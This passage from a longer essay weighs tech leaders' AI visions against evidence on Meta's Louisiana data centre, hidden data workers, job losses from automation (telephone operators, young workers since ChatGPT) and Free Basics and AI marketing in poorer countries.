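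### The town in Meta's essay

Zuckerberg cites Richland Parish, a rural district of about 20,000 people in Louisiana, as a community that gains from AI. About a quarter of its residents live below the poverty line. Sharecroppers farmed the site of Meta's Hyperion data centre there for generations before the state bought it in 2006, hoping to attract a car factory that was never built. *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos* (Goldman, 2026) reports that about 3,700 people were working on the project by March 2026.

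The teachers' $50,000 bonuses were real, up from $10,000 the year before, and tax on Meta's project did pay for the increase. The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns* explains that the money came from a one-cent sales tax, which the parish introduced in 1968, that supports its schools and applies to construction materials. Meta's first sales tax payment came to $22.4 million, more than the parish normally collects in a year. But this revenue will fall when construction ends, which Meta expects in 2030, and Louisiana has exempted the servers and other equipment from sales tax. The bonuses are good evidence that building a data centre can enrich a school district, but they are little guide to what running one will do.

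Jobs follow the same pattern. Meta first announced 500 permanent jobs. After the project grew to $50 billion, Louisiana's governor promised 7,500 construction jobs and more than 1,000 permanent ones, according to *Quiet Louisiana parish on edge over Meta's plans* (Wright, 2026). That is up to $50 million of investment for each permanent job. Rob Cleveland, who runs the regional development authority, told Goldman that people who would prefer a factory with 3,000 jobs are waiting for something that no longer exists. He may be right. Several local firms have grown, including an electrical company that credits Meta's project with a 40% increase in hiring.

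Outsiders can't easily check the promises made about data centres. In August 2026, state regulators rejected a judge's recommendation that Meta disclose how many jobs its centre would create and how much electricity it would use. One commissioner said disclosure would have a "chilling effect" on businesses. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S* that the two neighbouring towns have mostly Black populations and that residents fear the jobs aren't reaching them.

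Katie and Logan Stewart put more than $40,000 of savings into a food truck that sold over 100 meals a day, until a contractor brought in a caterer from another state and orders fell below 40. Meta told Goldman that feeding thousands of workers required a bigger operation, and that local vendors still supplied more than 600 meals a day. Erika James, a mother of two who rents in a mobile home park half an hour away, received an eviction notice after paying one day late. She says the owner told her husband that "they needed to make room for other tenants". The median house price in the parish rose from about $105,000 in November 2024 to $295,000 in May 2026. Few houses sell in such a small place, so the median can fluctuate, but the rise matches what tenants describe. Zuckerberg quotes the school superintendent but nobody in James's position.

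The risk to electricity bills lies in the future, because Hyperion isn't due to open until 2030. Zuckerberg writes that Meta keeps prices low by building its own generating capacity, and Meta (2026) says it pays the full cost of the energy its data centres use. In Louisiana, however, Entergy, the utility that also supplies households, plans to power the site. A utility recovers the cost of a power station from its customers over decades. Households are protected as long as Meta keeps paying, but if Meta left early, somebody else would have to cover the remaining cost. Arbaje (2026) writes in *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* that the expansion could require seven additional gas plants, which would increase that remaining cost.

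Meta has promised that by 2030 it will restore more water than it uses in the watersheds where it operates. That target covers a whole watershed over time, so meeting it wouldn't necessarily help a household with a problem at the tap. Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* mentions homes near a Meta site in Georgia where the water runs brown, though being nearby doesn't prove that Meta caused it. The evidence is more direct in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where the city suspended all wastewater discharge from data centres in July 2026 after a Meta contractor flushed a drug-resistant bacterium into its system, according to The Next Web. There is no comparable record yet for Richland Parish.

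### Why builders appear and data workers do not

Meta regularly features construction workers in its publicity. *Meta wants to train Americans to build its data centers* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company is spending $115 million on an academy that offers a free five-week course in building data centres. Meta has also paid more than $6 million for television advertisements about the jobs that data centres bring, according to *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (New York Times, 2026). One advertisement shows a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa.

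Subcontracting can't explain why builders appear and data workers don't, because both groups work for contractors.

| Workers | Employer and terms | Pay | Role in Zuckerberg's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer writers and raters, many countries | Freelance, with no promise of work | Per accurate task | Absent |
| Image labellers, Nairobi | Sama, until Meta ended the contract in 2026 | Low, according to Booth | Absent |
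| Moderators, Nairobi | Sama, until March 2023 | About $2.20 an hour, according to Motaung | Absent |
| Data centre builders, Louisiana | Contractors such as DPR and Mortenson, until about 2030 | "High-paying", according to Meta | Workers |

A better explanation is that Meta needs permission to build data centres. More than 500 American jurisdictions restrict or ban new ones, and The Next Web cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area. The television advertisements ran in state capitals and Washington, where officials can help or hinder construction. Companies don't need an American town's approval to send images to Nairobi for labelling, and the Kenyan government has been eager for the work.

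Showing data workers would also create problems for Meta. A film about the people who review footage from its glasses would alarm the customers who wear them, and publicly presenting moderators as part of the company might weaken its argument in court that it isn't their employer. Builders pose neither problem, and they are American, which suits a company that presents data centres as part of a national contest with China.

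Recruitment advertising supports this explanation, because it is aimed at data workers and gives them a central part. Mindrift's postings invite people to "help shape the future of AI", a role that chief executives' essays mostly reserve for the companies.

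## The workers whose jobs are replaced

AI has created work for data workers and builders, but other people may lose their jobs to it. Sam Altman responds to that worry in *The Intelligence Age* with the example of a lamplighter, who lit street lamps by hand before electric lighting. He writes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw today's world "would think the prosperity all around him was unimaginable" (quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*).

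### The gap in the lamplighter argument

Altman's argument is stronger than his lamplighter example suggests. He also points out that many of today's jobs would have looked like a waste of time to people a few hundred years ago. If they couldn't have predicted our jobs, our failure to picture the jobs of 2100 is poor evidence that there won't be any. In the past, machines ended some kinds of work, people found others, and later generations became much richer. Altman expects AI to have the same result.

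Sam Altman argues that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw our world would marvel at its prosperity. But people today never had that job to lose. A lamplighter who lost his round at fifty may have wanted it back for the rest of his life, and he is no longer alive to say so. He also had to pay rent during the years that Altman's story skips. Because Altman compares one generation with another, he leaves out the loss to workers who already have the jobs being replaced.

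Maginative objects that Altman, as a billionaire, sees the world differently from most people. That may explain why he finds the argument convincing, but the argument would have the same gap even if it came from a worker whose job had been replaced.

Researchers can test the argument using American telephone operators, because a machine nearly eliminated the job and records exist both of the people who held it and of those who would have taken it up a few years later.

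### What happened to the telephone operators

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard. Among young, white, American-born working women the figure was 4%. AT&T, the main telephone company, did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves, and by 1940 about 60% of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials.

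*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates how the switch to dial telephones affected workers by comparing cities that switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The study covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. Cities of that size usually converted every telephone at once, so the periods before and after the switch are easy to tell apart. Larger cities were more likely to switch, and the study adjusts for that.

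To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, ten years later. Historians usually lose track of women in the census when they marry and change their names, but here family trees on a genealogy website supplied the missing links. The study then compared operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood:

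$$\text{effect} = (\text{operators} - \text{similar women})_{\text{switched}} - (\text{operators} - \text{similar women})_{\text{not switched}}$$

Comparing operators with their neighbours controls for events that affected all working women in a city, such as a factory closing. Most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, and comparing cities controls for this and other usual changes in operators' lives.

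For the next generation, the study looked at all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 in each census. It compared cities that made the switch, before and after, with cities that still had operators. Each census captured a different group of women in this age range, and most had never worked at a switchboard.

| Outcome after the switch | Women who were already operators, up to ten years later | Women aged 16–25 in later censuses |
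|---|---|---|
| Working as an operator | 8 percentage points less likely, a drop of about a third | Number of operators down 50–80% |
| Working at all | About 4 points less likely; about 7 points for those over 25 | No detectable change |
| Type of work, if working | Occupations that paid about 5% less | More secretaries and restaurant workers; occupations that paid about 1% less |

Operators over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, lost the most. More than half of those who lost their jobs because of the switch were no longer working ten years later. Operators who had been at least 21 were also more likely to have moved away. The pay figures are approximate because they are based on typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, not on what each woman earned.

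"No detectable change" for the younger women is weaker evidence than it sounds. The operator jobs that disappeared had employed only 0.66% of all women in this group. The estimated change in their employment rate was almost exactly zero, but its standard error was 0.43 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a fall as large as the loss of those jobs. The growth of other occupations is more convincing evidence. The share of young working women employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8.

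Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have worked for the telephone company. But in the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the switch.

Altman is therefore right about later generations, at least in this case. Young women who came of age after the switch to dial telephones mostly found other work, and few of their granddaughters probably wanted to be operators. But the result contradicts any suggestion that the replaced workers themselves had little to regret. This case also doesn't test his claim about prosperity, because the dial telephone made hardly anyone richer. Telephone companies typically raised their rates when they introduced it, and each telephone saved a business less than an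 hour and a half a year.

The next generation may not adapt as easily to AI. The dial telephone replaced operators but not typists or filing clerks, so offices could hire the women who would have been operators. AI can also do much of the work of office clerks and receptionists. But few occupations today are likely to disappear as abruptly as the operator's, because a telephone company could disconnect a switchboard in minutes.

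### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They ranked occupations and divided them into five groups by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

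Overall employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. There is no sign of mass job loss in those figures. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Those two figures give the shortfall in the exposed occupations:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

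Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment in the other three groups. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Workers over 30 show no comparable shortfall.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more of them. If AI is the cause, the typical person it has replaced so far is an applicant who never got the job. The dial telephone did most harm to operators who already had jobs, whereas experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have mostly kept theirs. Young women in the 1930s also had fewer openings as operators, but other occupations made up for the loss. At the ADP firms, other occupations have not quite made up for it, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 2% while employment in every older group grew. Some of those young people may have found work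 at firms outside the sample.

Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and the average decline is steeper for young women.

Several findings suggest that AI is a cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and don't appear where people mostly use it as an aid. They are also largest in the states that use Claude most. The gap kept widening long after interest rates, another possible explanation, had peaked.

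Other findings make AI's role less certain. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could be hurting young graduates. Or AI could be best at the textbook knowledge graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

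Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore a better guide to office work at larger firms than to the whole economy.

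French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ clearly from that at other firms.

### Why other studies find little

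*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the unemployment rate of new graduates in June, July and August 2026, where many people expected AI's harm to appear. In data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey of American households, the rate did not jump compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

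Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, surveyed 1,250 American workers through YouGov in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers don't always know why an employer let them go. But 3% of all American workers would be roughly five million people.

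These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study measures something different. All three would be correct about a graduate who in 2021 would have become a junior programmer but now works in a café and is worse off for it. The payroll study would show one fewer programmer. Fairlie and Wu would count her as an employed graduate. In Dixon's survey, she would answer "no", because she never had a programming job to lose.

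The household survey represents the whole country but includes few young people in any one occupation, so it could miss a moderate change. The payroll data include far more of them, but only at firms that use ADP. From the figures up to mid-2026, it is reasonable to conclude that AI has not caused widespread unemployment but has probably made some first jobs harder to get, though nobody has established how much harder.

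### What company leaders say about lost jobs

In one of the starkest warnings, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) recount in an earlier version of their payroll study. Nothing that large has happened yet, but his five years run until 2030. The group he named is also the one in which the payroll data later showed the clearest losses. Company leaders rarely make such predictions about their own products, and this one is hard to dismiss as ordinary promotion, although he is also telling investors how much work the product might do.

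Mark Zuckerberg predicts that employment will grow over time, with Meta's own agent helping people adapt. But employment could grow without helping the people who lose their jobs. After the switch to dial telephones, for example, young women's employment held up, but many former operators were earning less or not working.

OpenAI says that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Altman and Pachocki want people to set direction, apply judgment and decide "what is worth doing". A company could automate every call centre in the world without breaking this promise, because it rules out only automating everything entirely. The tasks reserved for people also resemble a manager's, and most managers learned their judgment in the kind of junior jobs that employers now seem to be filling less often.

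Altman has been franker in person than in the lamplighter passage. At an investment conference in March 2026, he said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, which changes if people can't outwork a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI. He added, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his warning that the next few years will be "a painful adjustment". Altman still expects people to invent new kinds of work eventually. He thinks companies often blame AI for layoffs whether or not it is responsible, which is another reason not to measure AI's effects by counting layoff announcements.

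The phrase "a painful adjustment" covers the harm that the lamplighter argument leaves out, but doesn't identify who will suffer it. None of these statements describes what happens to a particular person who loses a job. Amodei gives only a percentage in his warning, and Zuckerberg predicts only a total. The people in Zuckerberg's essay include inventors, builders and teachers, but nobody whom AI has put out of work. Altman and Pachocki describe electricity reaching a rural town where people had preserved food with ice, but don't mention anyone who sold the ice. The video advertisements that promise to liberate workers show people who keep their jobs, and the father in Google's "Dream Job" has been raising a daughter rather than losing a job to AI. The closest example is the lamplighter, who is imaginary and sees the prosperity without receiving any of it.

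Company leaders imagine the people who will use their products in detail, without knowing who they will be. Altman and Pachocki, for example, picture someone using AI to make sense of a medical bill. They could as easily have pictured someone who used to answer patients' calls about their bills, and said what she does now, what it pays and how long it took her to find it. Company leaders could reply that they can't know who will lose a job, and that relatively few people say they have lost one so far, but neither point prevents them from imagining such a person.

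The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 women in two cities a year after they were displaced as telephone operators, for a 1933 report that Feigenbaum and Gross describe. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices, seven at private switchboards and four in factories. The remaining 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

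## People in poorer countries as scenery, market and recipient

People in poorer countries appear in corporate visions much more often than people who have lost their jobs. Computer advertisements of the 1990s mostly used them as scenery. When Facebook set out to connect the world in 2013, they became both recipients and a *market*, meaning people a company hopes to gain as customers. AI companies now show some of them as users, though rarely as authors.

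### The tourist at the keyboard

In 1997 Compaq, IBM and Origin advertised computer products with images of foreign places and people. Lisa Nakamura analysed these advertisements in a chapter of *Race in cyberspace* (edited by Kolko, Nakamura and Rodman, 2000). She named the chapter after Microsoft's slogan at the time, "Where do you want to go today?" According to Blackmon's *A Review of Cybertypes*, the advertisers used stereotyped signs of racial difference to put the viewer in the position of a tourist. In her 2002 book, excerpted in Whiki's *Nakamura 2002*, Nakamura connects pictures of "exotic travel" with an older colonial sense of freedom and mastery.

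A tourist chooses where to go, looks around and leaves, while the people being looked at stay where they are. Stocks, in *Lisa Nakamura, Cybertypes*, emphasises that these people also had to look untouched by the West. That would explain why they were shown as scenery and not as users, since a herdsman answering his e-mail would not have looked untouched.

IBM's slogan was "Solutions for a small planet". In an advertisement in Wired (1997), the company lists four customers for its internet services, all in rich countries: Japan Airlines, North America's National Hockey League, the Verona opera festival and a French wholesaler.

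A blog post, *Where do you want to go today?* (2007), makes the usual defence that advertisers have to speak to their target audience. Readers of *Wired* and the *New Yorker* were mostly affluent Americans, and IBM had no reason to show them a Kenyan accounts office. The post also complains that Nakamura spends little time on how customers received the advertisements. Both points are fair. A slogan about a small planet is also a much weaker claim than a promise to distribute benefits to everyone, so the world's population is a harsh standard for judging IBM, though a reasonable one for judging what Facebook promised sixteen years later.

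### Connectivity as a human right

In August 2013, 2.7 billion people, just over a third of the world, were online. *Is Connectivity a Human Right?* (Zuckerberg, 2013) set out a "rough plan" for connecting the next five billion. Zuckerberg expected most people to have smartphones within a decade but to be unable to afford data, which cost much more than the phone. He proposed that companies deliver data more efficiently, build apps that use less of it, and find a business model that gives phone companies a reason to bring people online. Facebook and six other companies, including Samsung, Nokia and Ericsson, founded Internet.org to carry out the plan.

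Zuckerberg had identified a specific complementary input that people lacked, which is unusual in corporate visions. In the full paper, Facebook's *Is Connectivity A Human Right?* (2013), he also acknowledged that serving everyone else might not be profitable, because existing users "have way more money than the rest of the world combined". This is some evidence that he meant what he said about rights. But companies often accept losses for years to establish themselves in a new market, so he could have had a commercial motive too.

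An article in The Conversation pointed out that many people without the internet might also lack basic necessities. The philosopher Peter Singer, writing for Project Syndicate in 2014, was more sympathetic to the plan. He acknowledged that it could sound like a push for more Facebook users, but thought the technological divide was as momentous as the racial divide that Martin Luther King had fought.

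Internet.org's main product was an app and website that Facebook renamed Free Basics in 2015. Participating phone companies let customers open certain simple websites without paying for data, an arrangement called *zero-rating*. The sites included Wikipedia, BBC News, a weather service and Facebook itself, mostly without photographs or video. Facebook hoped that people who had tried the free sites would see why the rest of the internet was worth paying for. Users' requests passed through Facebook's servers, so the company could record which services they used.

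### India says no

The plan met its strongest opposition in India, where Facebook launched the service with Reliance Communications in February 2015. Critics argued that it violated *net neutrality*, the principle that network companies should treat all online content alike. A small Indian company whose website wasn't in Free Basics would have to compete with rivals whose sites people could visit for free.

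Zuckerberg replied in the *Times of India* that December. He compared Free Basics to public libraries, which don't hold every book but still do a lot of good, and described Ganesh, a farmer in Maharashtra who had used it to prepare for the monsoon and look up crop prices. Unlike the people in the 1997 advertisements, Ganesh is a user with a purpose of his own. But the dispute was about who should choose the terms of his access, and using Free Basics didn't give him a say in that.

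Facebook also asked its Indian users to send the telecoms regulator messages of support. The regulator complained that Facebook hadn't passed on the consultation's four questions, so the messages didn't answer them. Facebook's campaign let these users take part in the debate, but mainly by adding to the number of supporters.

On February 8, 2016, India's telecom regulator prohibited phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on its content. Most Indians had yet to go online, and the regulator was concerned that whoever controlled their first access could shape their whole experience of the internet. Facebook withdrew Free Basics in India three days later. Many of the campaigners who had opposed it were already online, so they too were speaking for people who had little part in the argument.

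That September another company, Reliance Jio, launched a cheap high-speed mobile network. The share of Indians with regular internet access rose from less than a quarter in 2015 to about 70% in 2025. This growth shows that poorer Indians had another way to get online, which offered them far more than a short list of text-based sites. It doesn't show that the regulator was right, because Jio would probably have launched without the ban.

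*Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) traced the spread of Free Basics and found that it had expanded to some 32 African countries without much public scrutiny. A summary of the research from Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab gives two reasons. Facebook gave up grand publicity campaigns and worked more closely with civil society groups, while African digital rights activists faced threats from their own governments that seemed more urgent. Egypt's government posed such a threat. The service shut down there in December 2015, reportedly because Facebook had refused to let the authorities spy on its users.

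### What people did with Free Basics

Internet.org was reaching about 100 million people by April 2018, only 2% of the five billion in Zuckerberg's plan. That total includes people who would have been online anyway. For *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017), local members of Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, tested the Free Basics app in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. According to the Benton Institute's *'It's digital colonialism'*, their research concluded that Free Basics was not bringing people online for the first time.

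Other evidence suggests that most people didn't need it. When the Alliance for Affordable Internet surveyed mobile users in eight countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than 4% were using zero-rated services. Internet.org launched its app in Zambia in 2014, but Willems argued in *Beyond free basics* (2016) that cheap data bundles did more than the app for the growth of social media there. A day of Facebook cost two kwacha, about £0.15 at the time.

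Researchers disagree about how well Free Basics suited its intended users. Global Voices found that it offered little local content and too few languages, with only one local language each in Pakistan and the Philippines. Ellery Biddle, Global Voices' advocacy director, said Facebook was turning the user into "a mostly passive consumer of mostly western corporate content", as quoted in TechSpot's *New report slams Facebook's Free Basics program*. Facebook replied that the study was inaccurate and its sample too small, according to Digital Trends' *Is Facebook's free internet service really helpful?*. The study did cover only six of 63 countries, but that doesn't explain the missing languages.

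A larger audit, *Leveraging Facebook's Free Basics Engine for Web Service Deployment in Developing Regions* by Singh, Nanda and colleagues, was more favorable to Facebook. The team recruited people in 15 countries to collect lists of the available services. About 80% of the services were available in only one or two countries, which suggests that local developers were using the platform. The team also submitted its own services. Facebook approved one in two days and another in two weeks, and asked only for technical changes. The second, a collection of news headlines, attracted 95,600 visitors from more than 55 countries in about seven months.

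The two studies are compatible because they counted different sets of services. Singh and colleagues counted everything on the list, but the opening page displayed only two or three services under each topic, with the rest in a long list below. Global Voices' *Facebook's Free Basics Doesn't Connect You to the Global Internet* (2017) reports that the largest group of apps on that page in the six countries belonged to American companies. One was BabyCenter, which gave parents health information and collected data about potential customers for its owner, Johnson & Johnson. Users could scroll down to find local services, but Facebook had placed the foreign ones first.

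People could also do more than consume. Singh and colleagues built Awaaz, a service where residents of ten South African cities could report local problems. Several hundred people visited it in two months, and some reported faults with roads, water, electricity and schools. The numbers are small, and the researchers built the service themselves, but it is hard to call the visitors passive when they were using a free, restricted internet to demand something from their own officials.

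### Facebook in Myanmar

For some people, Facebook became the whole internet. When the news site Quartz commissioned surveys in 2015, 65% of Nigerian and 61% of Indonesian respondents agreed that "Facebook is the Internet", compared with 5% of Americans.

The consequences were worst in Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users equated it with the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Reuters reported the same year that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problematic posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

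The mission held Myanmar's military responsible for the violence and called for its commanders to be investigated for genocide. It couldn't measure how much Facebook had contributed, partly because the company didn't supply figures on hate speech in the country. Facebook later published an assessment it had commissioned, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

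Free Basics probably had only a small part in this. It arrived in Myanmar in June 2016, after cheap SIM cards and smartphones had brought millions of people to Facebook. The case is therefore weak evidence against zero-rating, but it strongly suggests that connecting people is not enough, because Facebook had users in Myanmar long before it hired enough workers who could understand what they wrote.

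### A Southeast Asian reply to Zuckerberg

Brendan Luyt, who teaches information studies at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, used this history to answer *The Future is for Everyone*. In an August 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he argued that Zuckerberg's essay assumes that "everyone" is a population to which a company can simply supply access, and that broad access to superintelligence is good for humanity in itself. Luyt thinks Facebook benefited most from the earlier promise because it gained new territories, and he cites election disinformation in the Philippines in 2022 as well as the violence in Myanmar.

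The two promises are alike in several ways:

| | Internet.org, 2013 | *The Future is for Everyone*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is supposed to gain | The next five billion people | Everyone |
| What is free | A selection of simple websites | Basic versions of Meta's AI |
| What costs money | The rest of the internet | Extra computing power, sold by auction |
| Who sets the terms | Facebook and phone companies | Meta |

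The auction is the weakest part of the new promise for people in poorer countries. An auction gives scarce computing power to whoever bids most, however low the price is. A student in Manila would bid against banks in New York. In 2013 Zuckerberg noted that Facebook's existing users had much more money than everybody else, and in 2026 he doesn't explain why this would no longer matter.

Meta has a reasonable defence. Huge numbers of people in Southeast Asia choose to use Facebook and WhatsApp, and a company can profit from a service that also helps its users. Even Global Voices accepted that some internet is better than none. A personal agent also differs from a social network because it doesn't need to spread one person's posts to millions of others.

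This is a better answer to Luyt's complaint about who profited than to the example of Myanmar. A Rohingya villager could give up Facebook and still be in danger from neighbours who used it. Millions of private agents could cause similar trouble if some of their users asked them to write propaganda, and Meta would again need staff who understood the language. Zuckerberg's essay contains no plan for any particular country, so readers in Myanmar or the Philippines can't tell whether Meta has prepared better this time.

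### Farmers, clinics and classrooms

Other companies' AI publicity is more specific about poorer countries. At the World Economic Forum in January 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a demonstration in which a farmer in rural India spoke to a chatbot in a local language about a government programme. When the bot directed him to a website, the farmer said he wasn't going to any website and wanted the bot to do it for him, and it did.

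This farmer plays a larger part than Ganesh did, because he refuses the first answer and gets a better one. The story also includes an Indian developer, who had adapted an American model to Indian government documents. Nadella was impressed by how quickly a model from the West Coast of the United States had reached a farmer. In his account the developer and the farmer are both active, but the technology still starts in America and spreads from there.

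Google has made language a large part of its publicity. In June 2024 it announced 110 new languages for Google Translate, about a quarter of them African, including Wolof and Luo. This is a great improvement on Free Basics. But the list doesn't indicate how well the software translates each language, and errors matter more in a clinic than in a holiday conversation.

OpenAI's best example is Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi and built a tool on an OpenAI model to check clinicians' decisions and warn them of possible mistakes. In July 2025, OpenAI published a study with Penda that covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

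The invented advertisement for smart glasses showed a mother and baby outside a clinic that had no nurse. By contrast, the publicity from OpenAI and Penda focuses on the clinicians, and a Kenyan company designed the tool. Of all the publicity discussed here, it gives the fullest picture of poorer people's healthcare and has the best evidence.

AI companies also want customers in these countries. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would give about half a million ChatGPT accounts to teachers and students in India. That November it made one of its cheaper subscriptions free there for a year, shortly after Google and Jio began offering Jio's customers a paid Gemini plan free for 18 months. These offers give Indians the same product that people elsewhere pay for, whereas Free Basics gave them a reduced one. But by the time the free period ends, a student may have come to rely on a service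 she can't afford.

Images could still return to using people in poorer countries as scenery, as in 1997. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) cites earlier findings that image generators associate an unspecified "person" with richer countries and depict people elsewhere through stereotypes. An advertiser who asked for a picture of a village clinic might unintentionally get one that treats the people in it as a backdrop. Publicity about farmers and patients still leaves out the women of colour who supply much of AI's data, as Nakamura points out in *The Inattention Economy* (2026).

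### Visions written in Delhi, Addis Ababa and Santiago

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India presented its own vision of AI's future and was also a market for foreign companies. Earlier summits in the series took place in Britain, South Korea and France. The Indian government organised this one around "people, planet and progress", with working groups on social inclusion and on wider access to computing power and data. Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, presented language models it had trained in India for Indian languages. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have been competing for Indian users, also attended.

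Governments and researchers elsewhere have written their own visions, though these are not corporate ones. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) gives priority to farming, health and education, and calls for investment in African data, skills and infrastructure. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, builds language technology for African languages. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a language model that institutions across Latin America have developed together. These governments and researchers have more reason than Zuckerberg to discuss electricity and internet connections, since many people in their countries lack them.

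The argument over whether to adapt foreign technology or resist it is older than AI. Sardar (1995), in *alt.civilizations.faq*, compared the settlement of cyberspace with the colonisation of non-Western cultures. Nakamura (2002), in *Alllooksame?*, contrasted this view with the work of the Sarai New Media Centre in Delhi, which was trying to make software for people who couldn't read. Jeebesh Bagchi, a member of Sarai, called India "a song and visual sign board culture". Another member, Shuddhabrata Sengupta, was willing to write Hindi in Roman letters online because computers that could display Hindi script cost too much. He expected this to feel inauthentic but thought gaining access was worth it.

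Sarai began with a person missing from the films of Philco-Ford, Apple and Microsoft, and asked what kind of computer she would need. It was a small organisation and couldn't build at Microsoft's scale, but the farmer who speaks to a chatbot in his own language is using the kind of computer Sarai had in mind.

Living in a poorer country doesn't give an author the same interests as its poorest people. A finance minister in New Delhi and a farm labourer in Bihar may want different things from AI. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African columnist, argues in *What if the doomers are wrong and AI solves everything?* (2026) that even if AI cured cancer and made fusion power work, ownership and access could remain concentrated among the wealthy, a division that exists within South Africa as well as between it and the United States. Sidley's complaint that optimists are wrong or silent about distribution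 is unfair to Amodei, who gave the subject a section, but it applies well to Zuckerberg's essay.

### Who is hopeful about AI

Surveys mostly find that people in poorer countries like AI, though one might expect them to dislike it if they felt excluded from these visions. In an Ipsos survey included in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

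Concern about AI doesn't always follow the division between rich and poor countries. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, 50% of Americans and 48% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In South Korea, which is rich, only 16% were.

The Ipsos survey also probably overstates enthusiasm in poorer countries, because it reaches people online. Its respondents in Indonesia are more urban, educated and connected than Indonesians in general, and are the most likely to gain from AI. Pew, which used face-to-face interviews in some poorer countries, found that only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States.

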